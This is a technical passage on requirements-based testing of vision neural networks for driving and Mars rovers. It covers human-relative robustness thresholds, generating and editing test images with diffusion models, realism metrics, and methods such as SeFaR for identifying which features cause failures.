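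### How strong a change may be

A feature that shouldn't change the correct answer can still make the task impossible when there is too much of it. For example, the Mars network must label big rocks. A dust storm does not remove a rock from the terrain, but thick dust can hide it from the camera. The test should not penalize the network for missing a rock that isn't visible in the image. It should still count failures in thin dust, because a rover needs to detect rocks in those conditions.

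Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, draw the line at human sight. If a change doesn't affect people's ability to recognise an object, it should not affect the network's ability either. To apply this rule, they need a measure of how much a change affects what people see. The setting on the software that makes the change won't do, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one. They use

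Δᵥ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and Δᵥ = 1 − VIF otherwise.

Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) is an existing formula that estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains in the changed one. It equals 1 when no information is lost, so Δᵥ ranges from 0 for no loss to 1 for total loss. A separate formula, based on the contrast that people can detect, determines whether a change is visible.

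About 2,000 people recruited online then decided whether photographs showed a car. They saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that stopped them from processing it further. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each of eight kinds of change, such as frost, blur and added noise, the researchers made 1,000 altered photographs and had five people judge each one. They sorted the results by Δᵥ, smoothed them into a curve, and used a statistical test to find the point where people became significantly less accurate than on the originals.

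The limit for frost was Δᵥ = 0.84, so a network should be as accurate on images with frost up to that level as on clear ones. The limit was 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for random shifts in colour. Hu and colleagues also set limits for a version of the requirement that needs no correct labels because it compares the network's answers before and after the image is changed.

The limits depend on the photographs. For the tiny, already blurry images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. A rover team could not use either number and would have to measure its own limits by showing people Martian images. This takes less effort than labelling a training set. Each kind of change requires 5,000 views of altered images at a fifth of a second each, or about 17 minutes of viewing in total, not counting the time people take to answer.

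Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, but failing did not always mean a large drop in accuracy. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. To pass, a network's average drop in accuracy plus 1.645 times the uncertainty in that drop must be zero or less. The uncertainty for ResNet50 was 0.61 percentage points. With that uncertainty, it could pass only by scoring about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones, which would put it above 100%. ResNet50 would have met a requirement that tolerated a drop of two points. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks did much worse, including one that fell from 99.36% to 91.33% when the contrast changed.

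A larger study found a clearer gap. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected answers from 7,718 people, who sorted images with 14 kinds of change into 16 categories. They plotted accuracy against Δᵥ for people and for each network, and compared the areas under the two curves. One score, the Human-Relative Model Robustness Index, is

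1 − (area by which people lead the network) / (area under the human curve).

The first score reaches 1 only if the network is at least as accurate as people at every level of change. The second score is the area by which the network leads people, divided by the area under the network's own curve. For example, suppose the area under the human curve is 0.80. People lead over most of the range, by an area of 0.12, and the network leads on the most damaged images, by an area of 0.02. The area under the network's curve is then 0.80 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.70, and its scores are 0.85 and about 0.03. Because the scores are separate, success on nearly ruined images can't offset failures on mildly damaged ones.

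No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gaps were largest for blurred images. With Gaussian noise (random variation added to every pixel), the three best networks were more accurate than people when Δᵥ was above 0.85.

### When human sight is not enough

One objection to this standard is that in thick fog, a car that sees no better than a person may hit the same pedestrian a person would. The participants also had only a fifth of a second per image, while a driver approaching an obstacle can often watch it for several seconds, so the measured limits may understate what people can see on the road.

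*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, an earlier position paper by Hu, Salay and colleagues, presents human performance as the minimum that a network must achieve. A manufacturer can require more, and networks can sometimes outperform people, as the results with heavy noise show, but this advantage may be limited to the distortions they were trained on. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), networks trained on one kind of distortion became better than people at handling it but improved little or not at all on others. A developer who needs a network to see better than people in fog therefore has to train and test it for fog specifically.

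Hu and colleagues also considered the opposite complaint, that human performance is too high a standard for networks. They kept that standard to make the comparison fair, and suggested that training on altered images might bring networks up to it. Shen and colleagues later retrained two classifiers this way, and both improved but still performed worse than people.

When dust or glare hides the object completely, a different requirement makes more sense. A rover should stop or slow down when its camera's view of the ground is blocked, whether or not there is a rock ahead. A tester can write this as a separate rule, with the blocked view as its precondition, and test rock detection only on images in which people can still find the rock.

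Many of SeFaR's edits do not fit the Δᵥ scale, because VIF is suited to changes that weaken the image or add noise to it, such as blur and frost. Swapping a sedan for a green truck replaces most of the pixels in that part of the picture, yet people can still see that a vehicle is ahead. In their position paper, Hu and colleagues left open how to write requirements for new clothes on a pedestrian or for shadows that cover part of an object. A tester can still use the human half of the method by briefly showing people the edited images and asking whether there is a vehicle close ahead. If most people answer correctly, the network should too. This method judges each image separately and does not set a general limit, so the tester has to collect new answers for every new set of images.

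### Where the features come from

Experts supplied the initial features for SeFaR's trees, and Mozumder and colleagues describe their selection as a "limited convenience sample". They chose features they considered uncontroversial, such as vehicle colour. For the driving network, they did not define a tree for weather, so the tests did not deliberately vary rain or snow. The tests included changes in lighting only because the VLM detected them in edited backgrounds.

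A checklist makes experts more thorough. CV-HAZOP lists 1,470 ways a computer vision system can go wrong. Each entry names a part of the process (such as the camera), one of its properties (such as focus), and a way that property can deviate. Hu and colleagues kept the 954 entries that a single altered image could represent, which excluded changes over time and problems in the algorithm. They then looked for software to produce these changes. Of 50 available transformations, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of those could vary smoothly in strength. They used eight. Most of the hazards on the list therefore went untested because there was no formula to produce them or no budget to test them. An image-editing model could produce some of the untested hazards from a description.

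Standards for operating conditions offer a ready-made hierarchy. A manufacturer has to define the operational design domain of an automated vehicle, meaning the conditions in which it is meant to operate. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard also known as ISO 34503, divides these conditions into three groups:

- scenery, including lanes, junctions, road surfaces and temporary structures
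- the environment, including rain, snow, wind, airborne particles and illumination
- moving elements, including other road users and the vehicle itself

A tester using this hierarchy would notice at once that SeFaR's driving trees lacked rain and snow. An earlier hierarchy from the British standards body BSI, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), known as PAS 1883, contributed to the international one. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025 and replaced it with a guide to applying ISO 34503 (BSI, 2025).

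These standards are meant to describe where and when a vehicle can drive, so they have little need to list details of appearance such as green paint, which caused more failures in SeFaR's tests than any other single feature of the vehicle ahead. ISO also warns that, in practice, no such definition covers everything a vehicle will meet on the road. A tester also can't copy the hierarchy straight into a feature tree, because its main entries include lanes and junctions, which are the subject of S4 and S5 and have to stay fixed when testing those requirements.

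Crash records contain features that a committee might not think of. Mozumder and colleagues cite several crash investigations to show why testing matters, but they do not draw features from them. Features from the Tempe crash could include a person pushing a bicycle, darkness, and a crossing point away from any crosswalk. Hu and colleagues mention crashes in which Tesla cars misclassified emergency vehicles. For the vehicle-in-front rule, a tester could add a fire truck under Type and flashing lights as a new feature of the vehicle ahead, without changing the rule's precondition.

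Investigators mostly record failures that hurt someone or caused damage. A network may misjudge teal cars every day without anyone reporting it, because the driver brakes in time. Records also don't cover conditions that no vehicle has yet met, which is a serious gap for a rover on Mars. A crash also combines many features, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. For example, readers cannot tell from the Tempe report whether the same software would have recognised the woman without the bicycle. A tester could compare edited images with and without one.

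AI models can propose features too. SeFaR's VLM found teal, lighting and the traffic-light pole by comparing images, without anyone having listed them. But it can only find what the editing model has already drawn, so it will not suggest an overturned truck if no edit produces one. Mozumder and colleagues also limited it to the experts' own features at the top level of each tree, because it tended to jump straight to details. It could add a new colour, but not a new branch directly under Background. A tester could instead ask a language model for a list of features before making any edits. That list could include the overturned truck, but a model trained on ordinary text and photographs is likely to suggest familiar hazards such as rain and fog before a shade of paint that happens to cause errors in one particular network.

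## Generating the test images

Once the tester has a precondition and a list of features that may vary, a generator can make new scenes from the text of the precondition, or an editing model can change one feature of an existing image. New scenes show how often the model under test breaks the requirement across many roads and vehicles, while edited images show which change makes it fail. RBT4DNN generates new scenes, and SeFaR edits existing images. SeFaR's driving tests combine the two methods by editing seed images from RBT4DNN's generators.

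### New scenes from the precondition

RBT4DNN starts with training images already labeled with glossary terms. For the vehicle-in-front rule, a program keeps only the images whose terms make "a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane" true. It gives them all the same caption, made up of the precondition and a trigger phrase, which is a fixed expression that the generator learns to associate with these images. Mozumder and colleagues then fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an openly available version of Flux, on these images with a LoRA. To make test images, they gave the fine-tuned model the same caption with fresh random noise each time. They generated 1,000 images per requirement and repeated the whole test ten times.

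Fine-tuning for one driving requirement took an average of 82.5 minutes on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Each requirement needs its own LoRA, so the seven driving requirements took nearly ten hours. Training one shared LoRA would take less time. The researchers tried two shared LoRAs on handwritten digits, one trained on the images for all the requirements and one on the whole labelled dataset, but the images from both satisfied the precondition less often than those from separate LoRAs.

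Flux can draw a street with a car ahead without fine-tuning, and the researchers tried several prompts to see if that was enough. One began "An image from a camera mounted at the top of a car's windshield" and continued with the precondition. The pictures looked plausible, but the camera height varied, and some showed cars driving towards the viewer.

Camera height matters because a network can learn to judge distance from how far below the horizon a vehicle's tires meet the road. In the image, this gap between the horizon and the tires is proportional to the camera's height divided by the distance to the vehicle. If the real camera is 1.5 meters above the road but Flux draws the scene as if from 1 meter, a car 8 meters away appears where a car 12 meters away would appear in the real camera's images, since 1/8 = 1.5/12. A network that accelerates has misjudged the distance only because the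 image was drawn from the wrong height, so the failure is little evidence of how it would drive with the real camera.

### Measuring realism and variety

To measure realism, Mozumder and colleagues compared the generated images with the training images that satisfy the same precondition, using the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). An image classifier called Inception first turns every image into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its content. A formula called a kernel then compares two lists, a and b:

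k(a, b) = (a·b / 2048 + 1)³

Here a·b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. If r and r' stand for two training images and g and g' for two generated ones,

KID = average k(r, r') + average k(g, g') − 2 × average k(r, g).

For a simplified example, suppose each image has one number instead of 2,048, so that k(a, b) = (ab + 1)³. If every training and generated image has the number 1, KID is 8 + 8 − 16 = 0. If the generated images all have the number 0 instead, KID is 8 + 1 − 2 = 7. A lower score means the two sets are more alike.

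For the vehicle-in-front rule, fine-tuning reduced KID from 0.149 to 0.036. Across all seven driving requirements, scores ranged from 0.113 to 0.312 with prompting alone and from 0.030 to 0.048 with fine-tuning. The researchers chose KID because the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is inaccurate for small sets of images. However, KID scores can still rise when there are fewer than 500 images, and some preconditions left fewer than 300. The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is more reliable than any single score because both used the same training images.

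Fine-tuning helped much less with faces. On average it reduced KID by 1.3% when a VLM had labelled the training images and by 26.4% when people had, compared with 75% for digits and driving scenes. Flux had probably already learned from so many portraits that fine-tuning added little. A team whose camera takes ordinary-looking photographs may therefore gain less from fine-tuning than a team whose images come from a rover.

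The second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares how often glossary terms occur in the two sets. If P and Q are the distributions of terms in the training images and the generated images, and M is the average of the two, the divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) is the sum of P(t) × log(P(t) / M(t)) over all terms t.

The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same. For example, suppose half of the training images have a vehicle in the lane to the left. If 80% of the generated images have one, the divergence is about 0.07 with logarithms in base 2. If 74% have one, it is about 0.04.

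Among the driving requirements, fine-tuning reduced the divergence most for the rule about a vehicle close by in the lane to the right, from 0.296 to 0.024. It reduced the divergence least for the vehicle-in-front rule, from 0.071 to 0.043. Prompting alone therefore produced a fairly normal mix of features for that rule, and the main fault was how the images looked.

Several of the researchers also looked at 30 failing images from each of the ten cases where the pass rate was below 90%, and agreed that all 300 were realistic. Two of the face requirements counted as two cases each, one for each way of labelling the training images. These researchers had developed the method themselves, so outsiders might judge the images more strictly.

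A generator that copied its training images would score almost perfectly on both KID and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so good scores do not prove that the test images are new. A generator with good scores also shares the gaps in its training data. The driving images come from one simulated town, so a generator that imitates them closely will rarely produce snow. An editing model can add snow on request because it learned from other pictures what snow looks like.

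### Changing one feature of a seed image

SeFaR makes and tests its edited images with a procedure called PerturbAndCheck:

1. Take the next feature, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead.
2. For each seed image, request ten edited versions in which that feature is different.
3. Run the model under test on each edited image.
4. If the output breaks the postcondition, store the seed image and the edited image as a pair under that feature.

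The procedure checks only the postcondition, so the tester has to check separately that each edit preserved the precondition.

Mozumder and colleagues used 100 seed images for each requirement. The seed images for the driving network and the NASA rover came from fine-tuned generators, because the rover's photographs were mostly consecutive, nearly identical video frames. The Mars photographs were varied enough to use directly. The model under test had to pass on every seed image, so the failure rates describe only scenes it handled correctly before the edit. The rates could be higher or lower on other scenes.

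The researchers edited the images with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an open model that ranked among the top three of its kind on a public leaderboard and did better than an editing version of Flux in early trials. For each feature, they gave ChatGPT a template and a description, and it wrote a prompt with the change to make and a negative prompt with changes to avoid. For the vehicle-in-front rule, the changes to avoid could include moving the vehicle or altering the lane markings.

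Diffusion models usually apply a negative prompt by making two estimates at each denoising step, one with each text, and combining them:

estimate = negative + w × (positive − negative)

With w above 1, the picture moves past the positive estimate, away from the negative one. If a pixel's value is 0.5 in the negative estimate and 0.4 in the positive one, setting w to 2 gives 0.3. This makes unwanted changes less likely but can't rule them out.

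Qwen-Image-Edit regenerates the whole image, so a network might fail because of slight differences in texture rather than the requested change. In the SeFaR tests of the vehicle-in-front rule, the network didn't break the rule on any of 1,000 background edits. The new textures alone evidently don't make it accelerate, so its failures after a change to the vehicle are probably caused by that change. For the rule against steering left from the leftmost lane, most background edits led to failures, so a tester would need another control, such as asking the editor to reproduce the seed image unchanged.

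### How many images a feature tree needs

With 100 seed images and ten edits each, every feature needs 1,000 images. The tree for the vehicle in front has nine named features: the root, Color, Type, three colours, and three vehicle types. Testing all nine takes 9,000 images, and testing the nine combinations of colour and type, such as a green truck, takes another 9,000.

SeFaR saves work by starting with general features and testing specific ones only where the network fails. It might use 1,000 images for the root, 2,000 for Color and Type, 4,000 for blue, green, teal and truck, and 1,000 for green trucks, for a total of 8,000. The saving grows with the size of the tree. With ten colours and ten types, testing all 123 features and combinations would take 123,000 images.

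But a general request may not produce much variety. When the researchers asked for a change in the weather on Mars, most of the edited images showed strong winds, and the network didn't fail on any of them. When they asked specifically for a dust storm, it failed on 2.4% of the images. SeFaR would have missed these failures if it had stopped at the general feature. A tester can avoid this by counting how many images show each specific feature before ruling out the rest of the branch.

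### Rewriting a caption

SeFaR needs someone to list the features, but *DILLEMA*, by Baresi, Hu and colleagues, uses a language model to find them. A captioning model first describes the picture, for example as a dark, foggy street with a grey car. The researchers tell the language model what task the tested network performs, and it picks out the words in the caption that could change without affecting the correct answer. It then writes a new caption with alternatives, such as a snowy, sunlit road with a white car. A diffusion model generates an image from this caption, and an extra network called ControlNet guides it to follow the outlines in the original image.

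The outlines fix the layout, but the diffusion model regenerates everything between them. A request for a white car can therefore also change the road surface or the buildings. The language model can change several words at once, although the tester can limit it to one.

Baresi and colleagues took 25 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and made five new versions of each image, 125,000 in total. ResNet18, a small classifier, got 5.26% of the original images wrong and 53.29% of the new ones. For the larger ResNet152, the error rate rose from 1.47% to 42.33%. The increase looks larger than it would with a typical set of photographs, since ResNet18 gets about 30% of ImageNet's standard validation images wrong.

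Some of the new images were also faulty. People judged that only one of 300 randomly chosen images no longer matched its label, but they rejected 17.3% of 100 sampled images that ResNet18 had misclassified. These results are inconsistent, because if ResNet18 misclassified about half of the images and 17.3% of those were faulty, at least 9% of all the images were faulty, or about 27 in 300. Baresi and colleagues used the higher fault rate, 17.3%, to adjust the average error rate of the three classifiers from 47.0% to 38.9%.

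The errors were also concentrated in certain seed images. For 33.29% of the seed images, all five versions caused errors, and for 24.85% none did. If every version had an independent, even chance of causing an error, each figure would be about 3%. SeFaR's 1,000 images per feature come from 100 scenes, so its failures may be concentrated too. A failure rate of 25% could mean that every scene fails in two or three of its ten versions, or that a quarter of the scenes always fail. Testers should also count failures by seed image to distinguish these cases.

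In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) also rewrite captions, but they change only one thing at a time: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the kind of picture (from a photograph to a painting, for example). They trained a language model to do this with about 600 examples and used it to make about 35,000 caption edits for ImageNet photographs. A filter discards any edit that comes too close to the photograph's correct label.

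LANCE keeps the rest of the photograph recognisable through inversion, which runs the diffusion process backwards to find noise from which the model would recreate the photograph. The model then starts from this noise with the new caption. For part of the process, it reuses internal maps from the original that record how regions of the picture relate to one another. Reusing them for longer preserves more of the layout, but a new background needs more freedom than a new adjective. LANCE therefore tries several settings and scores each result with CLIP:

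score = cos(E(x') − E(x), E(c') − E(c))

Here x and x' are the original and edited images, c and c' are their captions, and E is the list of numbers that CLIP assigns to an image or caption. The score is close to 1 if the image changed in the same direction as the caption. Prabhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell consistently across a range of classifiers. For example, a ResNet-50 that correctly recognised a dog sled was highly sensitive to the breed of the dog.

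Both methods need changes before they can test the vehicle-in-front rule. A caption such as "a black car on a city street" doesn't give the car's distance or lane, so the language model has no words about them to preserve. The outlines in DILLEMA would normally keep the car in place. LANCE is less likely to do so when the background changes, because it then reuses the layout for a smaller part of the process. A tester using either method would have to add the precondition to the instructions and check every image against it.

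### Masks and graded changes

A mask gives more control over the rest of the picture. Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2023), in *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI*, used one network to mask the main object in a photograph and a diffusion model to fill the masked area with something else. In one example, a dog wearing sunglasses in the back seat of a car became a panda. The method is meant to leave everything outside the mask unchanged.

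For the vehicle-in-front rule, masking only the sedan would leave the lane markings and buildings unchanged. But a truck drawn to fit the masked area would be too small for its distance, and the sedan's shadow might remain on the road. A larger mask would leave room for the truck and a new shadow, but it would also let the model redraw some of the lane markings.

Missaoui and colleagues scored the edited images with three automatic measures. Of their edited animal photographs, 92.0% passed on FID, 58% on CLIP, and 49.44% on structural similarity (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the edited image with those of the original, so even a perfect edit from a dog to a panda loses marks because the panda doesn't look like the dog. A tester who used SSIM to select test images would tend to discard those with the largest changes.

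All of these methods make one change at whatever strength the model produces. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses diffusion models to increase a change gradually, and compares more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on the resulting images. The object's category should stay the same while its appearance or surroundings change. Earlier work with blur and noise showed that a classifier with lower overall accuracy may still lose accuracy more slowly as images get worse, which a test at a single strength would miss.

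One way to vary the strength of a change is to train a LoRA for it and scale the correction BA that it adds to the image generator's weights W. The generator then uses W + sBA, where s = 0 leaves it unchanged and larger values produce more of the feature. With a LoRA for Martian dust, a tester could raise s in steps, for as long as people can still see the big rocks, and record the value at which the vision model first misses one.

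### Painting over a simulated scene

A tester can also lay out the scene in a simulator and have a generative model make it look real. Mozumder and colleagues cite hybrids of this kind for driving and for Martian terrain. If a test needs a truck eight meters ahead, the simulator places it at exactly that distance and draws it at the right size, and the generative model then adds paint, dirt and reflections. As long as the generative model keeps the truck's outline, the tester doesn't need a second network to estimate the distance.

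In DILLEMA's second experiment, Baresi and colleagues made 10,000 new versions of images from SHIFT, a synthetic driving dataset that labels the object or surface each pixel belongs to. The new versions had different weather, light and colours. They asked people to check 100 of these. Among the images on which the judges agreed, the road was preserved in 98.9%, vehicles in all 24 images that contained any, and pedestrians in only 11 of 13. Pedestrians may be harder to preserve because a distant person has a small outline, which the diffusion model can easily turn into something else.

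The researchers also ran a network that labels every pixel. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 87% for vehicles and from 72% to 38% for pedestrians. Pedestrians missing from the generated images may explain part of the second drop, because the original map still marks a pedestrian where the diffusion model has put a wall. If 2 in 13 pedestrians disappeared, that alone would lower the accuracy from 72% to about 61%. Thirteen images are too few for a reliable estimate, but the remaining drop is large enough that the network probably also missed many pedestrians who were still there.

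Accuracy on sidewalks fell from 97% to 38%, and the network labelled 27% of sidewalk pixels as road. An outline marks the edge of a sidewalk but doesn't specify what is on either side, so the diffusion model may have painted some of the sidewalks as road. A tester could reduce such mistakes by giving the generative model the full map of objects and surfaces instead of just the outlines.

### Editors from 2026 and the step to video

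Editing models differ in the kinds of change they handle well. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) separates changes to one object, changes to the whole image, and changes to the positions of objects, along with image repair and instructions that require reasoning. Painting a truck green changes one object, while adding a dust storm changes the whole image. For the vehicle-in-front rule, a tester might want to change a vehicle's position by moving it from eight meters away to six, since the precondition still holds.

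*HorizonWeaver* (2026) reports that general-purpose editors struggle to follow detailed instructions and to preserve the rest of a road scene, and that most handle either single objects or whole scenes. The HorizonWeaver editor is built for driving scenes and can do both. It was trained on pairs of real and synthetic images from three driving datasets. SeFaR's editor is replaceable, so a tester could use a specialised one without changing the rest of the method.

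*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a way to limit bad edits. A detector lists the objects in the front camera's image, and a VLM proposes at most one change. A program rejects any proposal that is not on a fixed list, and an editor called FireRed-Image-Edit applies the accepted ones. The researchers then rerun the driving network with the edited image and its other inputs unchanged, which isolates the effect of the image. But the edited image can contradict the other inputs, for example if it shows an added stopped truck while the recorded motion is that of a car on an open road. The fixed list also rules out unexpected findings, such as teal in SeFaR.

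SeFaR has no special rule for choosing which 100 passing images to edit. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026), a method for generating training data, starts from scenes in which a detector performs badly and looks for similar ones to edit. It scores the similarity of scenes x and y as

sim(x, y) = λ cos(layout of x, layout of y) + (1 − λ) cos(motion of x, motion of y),

where "motion" is the movement of the camera car and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the layout. If the layouts score 0.9, the motions score 0.5 and λ is 0.75, the similarity is 0.8. A tester could use the same score to find seed images close to known failures, although the resulting failure rate would no longer describe ordinary scenes.

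DriveDreamer-RSI's layout description also covers changes over time. RBT4DNN and SeFaR test one image at a time, which is enough for the vehicle-in-front rule because it mentions only the vehicle's position. A rule about a vehicle that cuts into the lane needs a sequence of images. The generator would have to keep the vehicle the same colour and size from frame to frame and move it in a physically possible way, and an error in any frame could cause a false alarm.

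### Choosing a route

Diffusion models take longer than older generators to produce each image, but they can be much faster to adapt when the pictures are complicated. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared a diffusion model with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Training the GAN on ImageNet took 15 days on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning a diffusion model for a single ImageNet category took 30 minutes. The diffusion model took about two seconds to generate each image, compared with about 0.02 seconds for the GAN. For handwritten digits, the diffusion model also took longer to adapt, at nearly seven hours compared with nine minutes for the GAN.

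Diffusion models' slower image generation is worthwhile only when the subject is complicated. Maryam and colleagues altered generated images until a classifier failed, then asked people whether the results still belonged to the dataset. With the larger of two step sizes, people accepted all of the diffusion model's pizza images and 87% of the GAN's. For handwritten digits, they accepted 40% of the diffusion model's images but 74% of those from a variational autoencoder, a simple generator that had trained in six minutes. The variational autoencoder is therefore a sensible first choice for small, plain images.

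Editing needs no training but requires many images. The DILLEMA experiments took about 2.8 seconds of processor time per ImageNet image and 8.6 seconds per driving image. At the driving-image rate, the 8,000 images for the vehicle-in-front tree would take about 19 hours. Fine-tuning a generator for the same requirement and generating 1,000 images would take less than four hours if each image also took 8.6 seconds.

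Generating new scenes is suited to measuring how often a network breaks the requirement, especially when the dataset contains few suitable images. Editing is suited to finding out what makes the network fail, and starts from images on which it passes. If there are too few of these, the tester can generate scenes, keep those on which the network passes, and edit them.

| Route | Data needed | Control over one feature | Variety | Cost |
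|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes from a fine-tuned generator | Labelled images that satisfy the precondition; sometimes fewer than 300 | Low, because everything outside the precondition can change at once | Many different scenes, mostly within the range of the training images | About 82 minutes of fine-tuning per driving requirement on one A100, plus generation |
| Edits from a written instruction | Images on which the model passes; SeFaR used 100 | High if the editor follows the instruction | New colours, objects and weather, but in the same scenes | No training; 1,000 edits per feature in SeFaR |
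| New caption with the original outlines | Existing labelled images | Medium, because colours and textures can change everywhere | New weather, light and colours in the same layout | No training; about 3 to 9 seconds per image in DILLEMA |
| Filling a mask | Existing images and an outline of the object | High outside the mask | New objects that fit the hole | No training; one outline and one generated filling per image |
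| Painting over a simulated scene | A simulator that can build the scene | High for position, lower for appearance | Any layout the simulator supports | Building the scenes, plus generation |

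## Finding the features that cause failure

When the driving network accelerates towards an edited vehicle, SeFaR stores the edited image with its seed image. A thousand edits of the vehicle ahead may produce a hundred or more of these pairs. Replacing a vehicle usually changes several features at once. For example, a black sedan may become a taller, shinier blue truck. To repair the network, the developer needs to know which of these changes made it accelerate.

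### How SeFaR names what changed

SeFaR looks for changes that many failing pairs have in common, using a procedure called DetectViolatingFeatures. Suppose that it has just edited the colour of the vehicle ahead. The procedure then works as follows:

1. A VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compares each failing image with its seed image and reports which of the listed colours (blue, green or black) appear only in the edited image.
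2. To catch unlisted colours such as teal, the VLM also answers an open question about how the colour has changed.
3. A sentence encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. A clustering program starts with every phrase in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. "Blue" and "Dark Blue" end up together.
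5. SeFaR keeps the groups that cover the most pairs. The tester chooses how many to keep.

Each group that remains gives SeFaR a candidate feature and a set of failing images that show it. In the next round, SeFaR edits only the candidates. It drops features that caused no failures and gives low priority to those that caused few. In the running example, the first round replaced the whole vehicle, and the failing pairs pointed to changes in colour and type. SeFaR then changed colour and type separately. The colour edits led to blue, green and teal, and the type edits led to trucks. SeFaR also tested the combination of green and truck.

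The groups depend on when the clustering program stops merging. If it stops late, it may merge teal into the blue group. If it stops early, it may leave "navy" and "dark blue" in separate groups that are both too small to keep. SeFaR saves the images from the groups it drops, so a tester can go back to them.

The VLM can also get the changes wrong. Neither of Mozumder and colleagues' two research questions covers how accurate its descriptions are. A wrong description wastes some computation, but the next round should expose it, because editing the named feature will cause few failures. An omission is harder to catch because, if the VLM's description leaves out that the new vehicles are shinier, nothing prompts SeFaR to test shininess.

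### A common feature may not be a harmful one

The blue group covered 69% of the image pairs, but blue paint was not the network's main weakness. When SeFaR changed only the vehicle's color to blue, the network failed on 11.3% of the images, compared with 39.7% when the vehicle was green.

The two kinds of percentage answer different questions. The 69% is the share of failures that involve blue, while the 11.3% is the share of blue vehicles that lead to failure. They are related by

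share of failures that are blue = share of edits that are blue × failure rate for blue / overall failure rate.

A colour can therefore dominate the failures just because the image-editing model uses it often. Suppose that SeFaR asks for 1,000 changes of colour without saying which colour, and the editing model paints most of the vehicles blue:

| New colour | Edited images | Failures | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
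|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 700 | 79 | 11.3% | 69% |
| Green | 50 | 20 | 40% | 18% |
| Other | 250 | 15 | 6% | 13% |

The numbers of edited images are invented, but they show how both published figures for blue can be true. Blue accounts for most failures, although green is more than three times as likely to cause one. If the tester kept only the largest group, SeFaR would never test green.

The second round removes this distortion by requesting 1,000 edits for each colour. It also helps separate the effects of changes that occurred together. If most of the blue vehicles in the first round were also trucks, the failing pairs alone could not show whether the paint or the shape caused the failures. Changing only the paint on the seed vehicle tests the effect of colour much better, provided the editing model changes nothing else.

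A tester could get a better list of candidates by also describing the images on which the network passed. In the example, blue vehicles make up 69% of the failures and 70% of the passes, so blue is no more common among the failures. Green vehicles make up 18% of the failures but only 3% of the passes, which would put green at the top of the list. Mozumder and colleagues write in their introduction that SeFaR analyses both kinds of image, but their algorithm stores and groups only the failures. Describing every passing image would require many more VLM queries, but a random sample would probably be enough.

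An older method does learn from both. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) wrote Scenic programs for four traffic scenes and rendered them with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Each program sets the weather, colours and positions, so the researchers knew these features for every image without using a VLM. For each scene, they ran an object detector on 950 images and used standard algorithms to find rules that separated the correct detections from the incorrect ones. They then added each rule for failures to the Scenic program and generated 500 new images to test it, much as SeFaR tests a candidate with new edits.

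In a scene where a car cuts across a traffic island, the detector was wrong on 34.7% of the original images. The best rule required the car to be a model called Pranger, within 8.84 meters, and on one part of the road. The detector was wrong on 87.2% of new images that followed this rule. In the other three scenes, the error rate rose from 27.7% to 44.9%, from 38.3% to 83.4%, and from 10.4% to 57.3% on new images that followed the best rule for each scene.

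These increases show that the rules describe difficult scenes, but a rule with three conditions doesn't show which of them matters. The rules also missed most of the failures in the held-out images, and some rules matched none of those failures. Kim and colleagues could find only features that they could control in the game, and their control was incomplete. In the scene with the smallest increase, the game added pedestrians near the camera that the program had not specified, and the detector often mistook them for cars.

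### What made the three networks fail

The failure rates below were measured by editing named features, with 1,000 edited images per row. S1 is the vehicle-in-front rule, S3 requires the car to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is close ahead, S5 forbids steering left from the leftmost lane, and A1 requires the Mars network to label big rocks.

| Requirement | What SeFaR changed | Failure rate |
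|---|---|---|
| S1 | Vehicle ahead to green | 39.7% |
| S1 | Vehicle ahead to a green truck | 25.5% |
| S1 | Vehicle ahead to blue | 11.3% |
| S1 | Vehicle ahead to a truck | 10.5% |
| S3 | Lighting | 19.2% |
| S5 | Lighting | 29.1% |
| S5 | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| S5 | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| S5 | Light from the sky and a building | 40.8% |
| A1 | Weather to a dust storm | 2.4% |

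Mozumder and colleagues report that, of the single features of the vehicle ahead, green, blue and truck had the highest failure rates. Teal, which SeFaR discovered on its own, must therefore have caused failures no more often than trucks did. The discovery still shows that asking the open question can reveal features the experts left out, but the experts had already listed the most harmful colour.

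The NASA rover's detector has to label traffic cones and pedestrians in its path. It failed more often after broad changes to the natural or man-made surroundings than after changes to single details such as tree shadows. The Mars network was the least sensitive of the three. Of the changes to the weather and to the elements on the ground, only the dust storms made it miss the big rocks.

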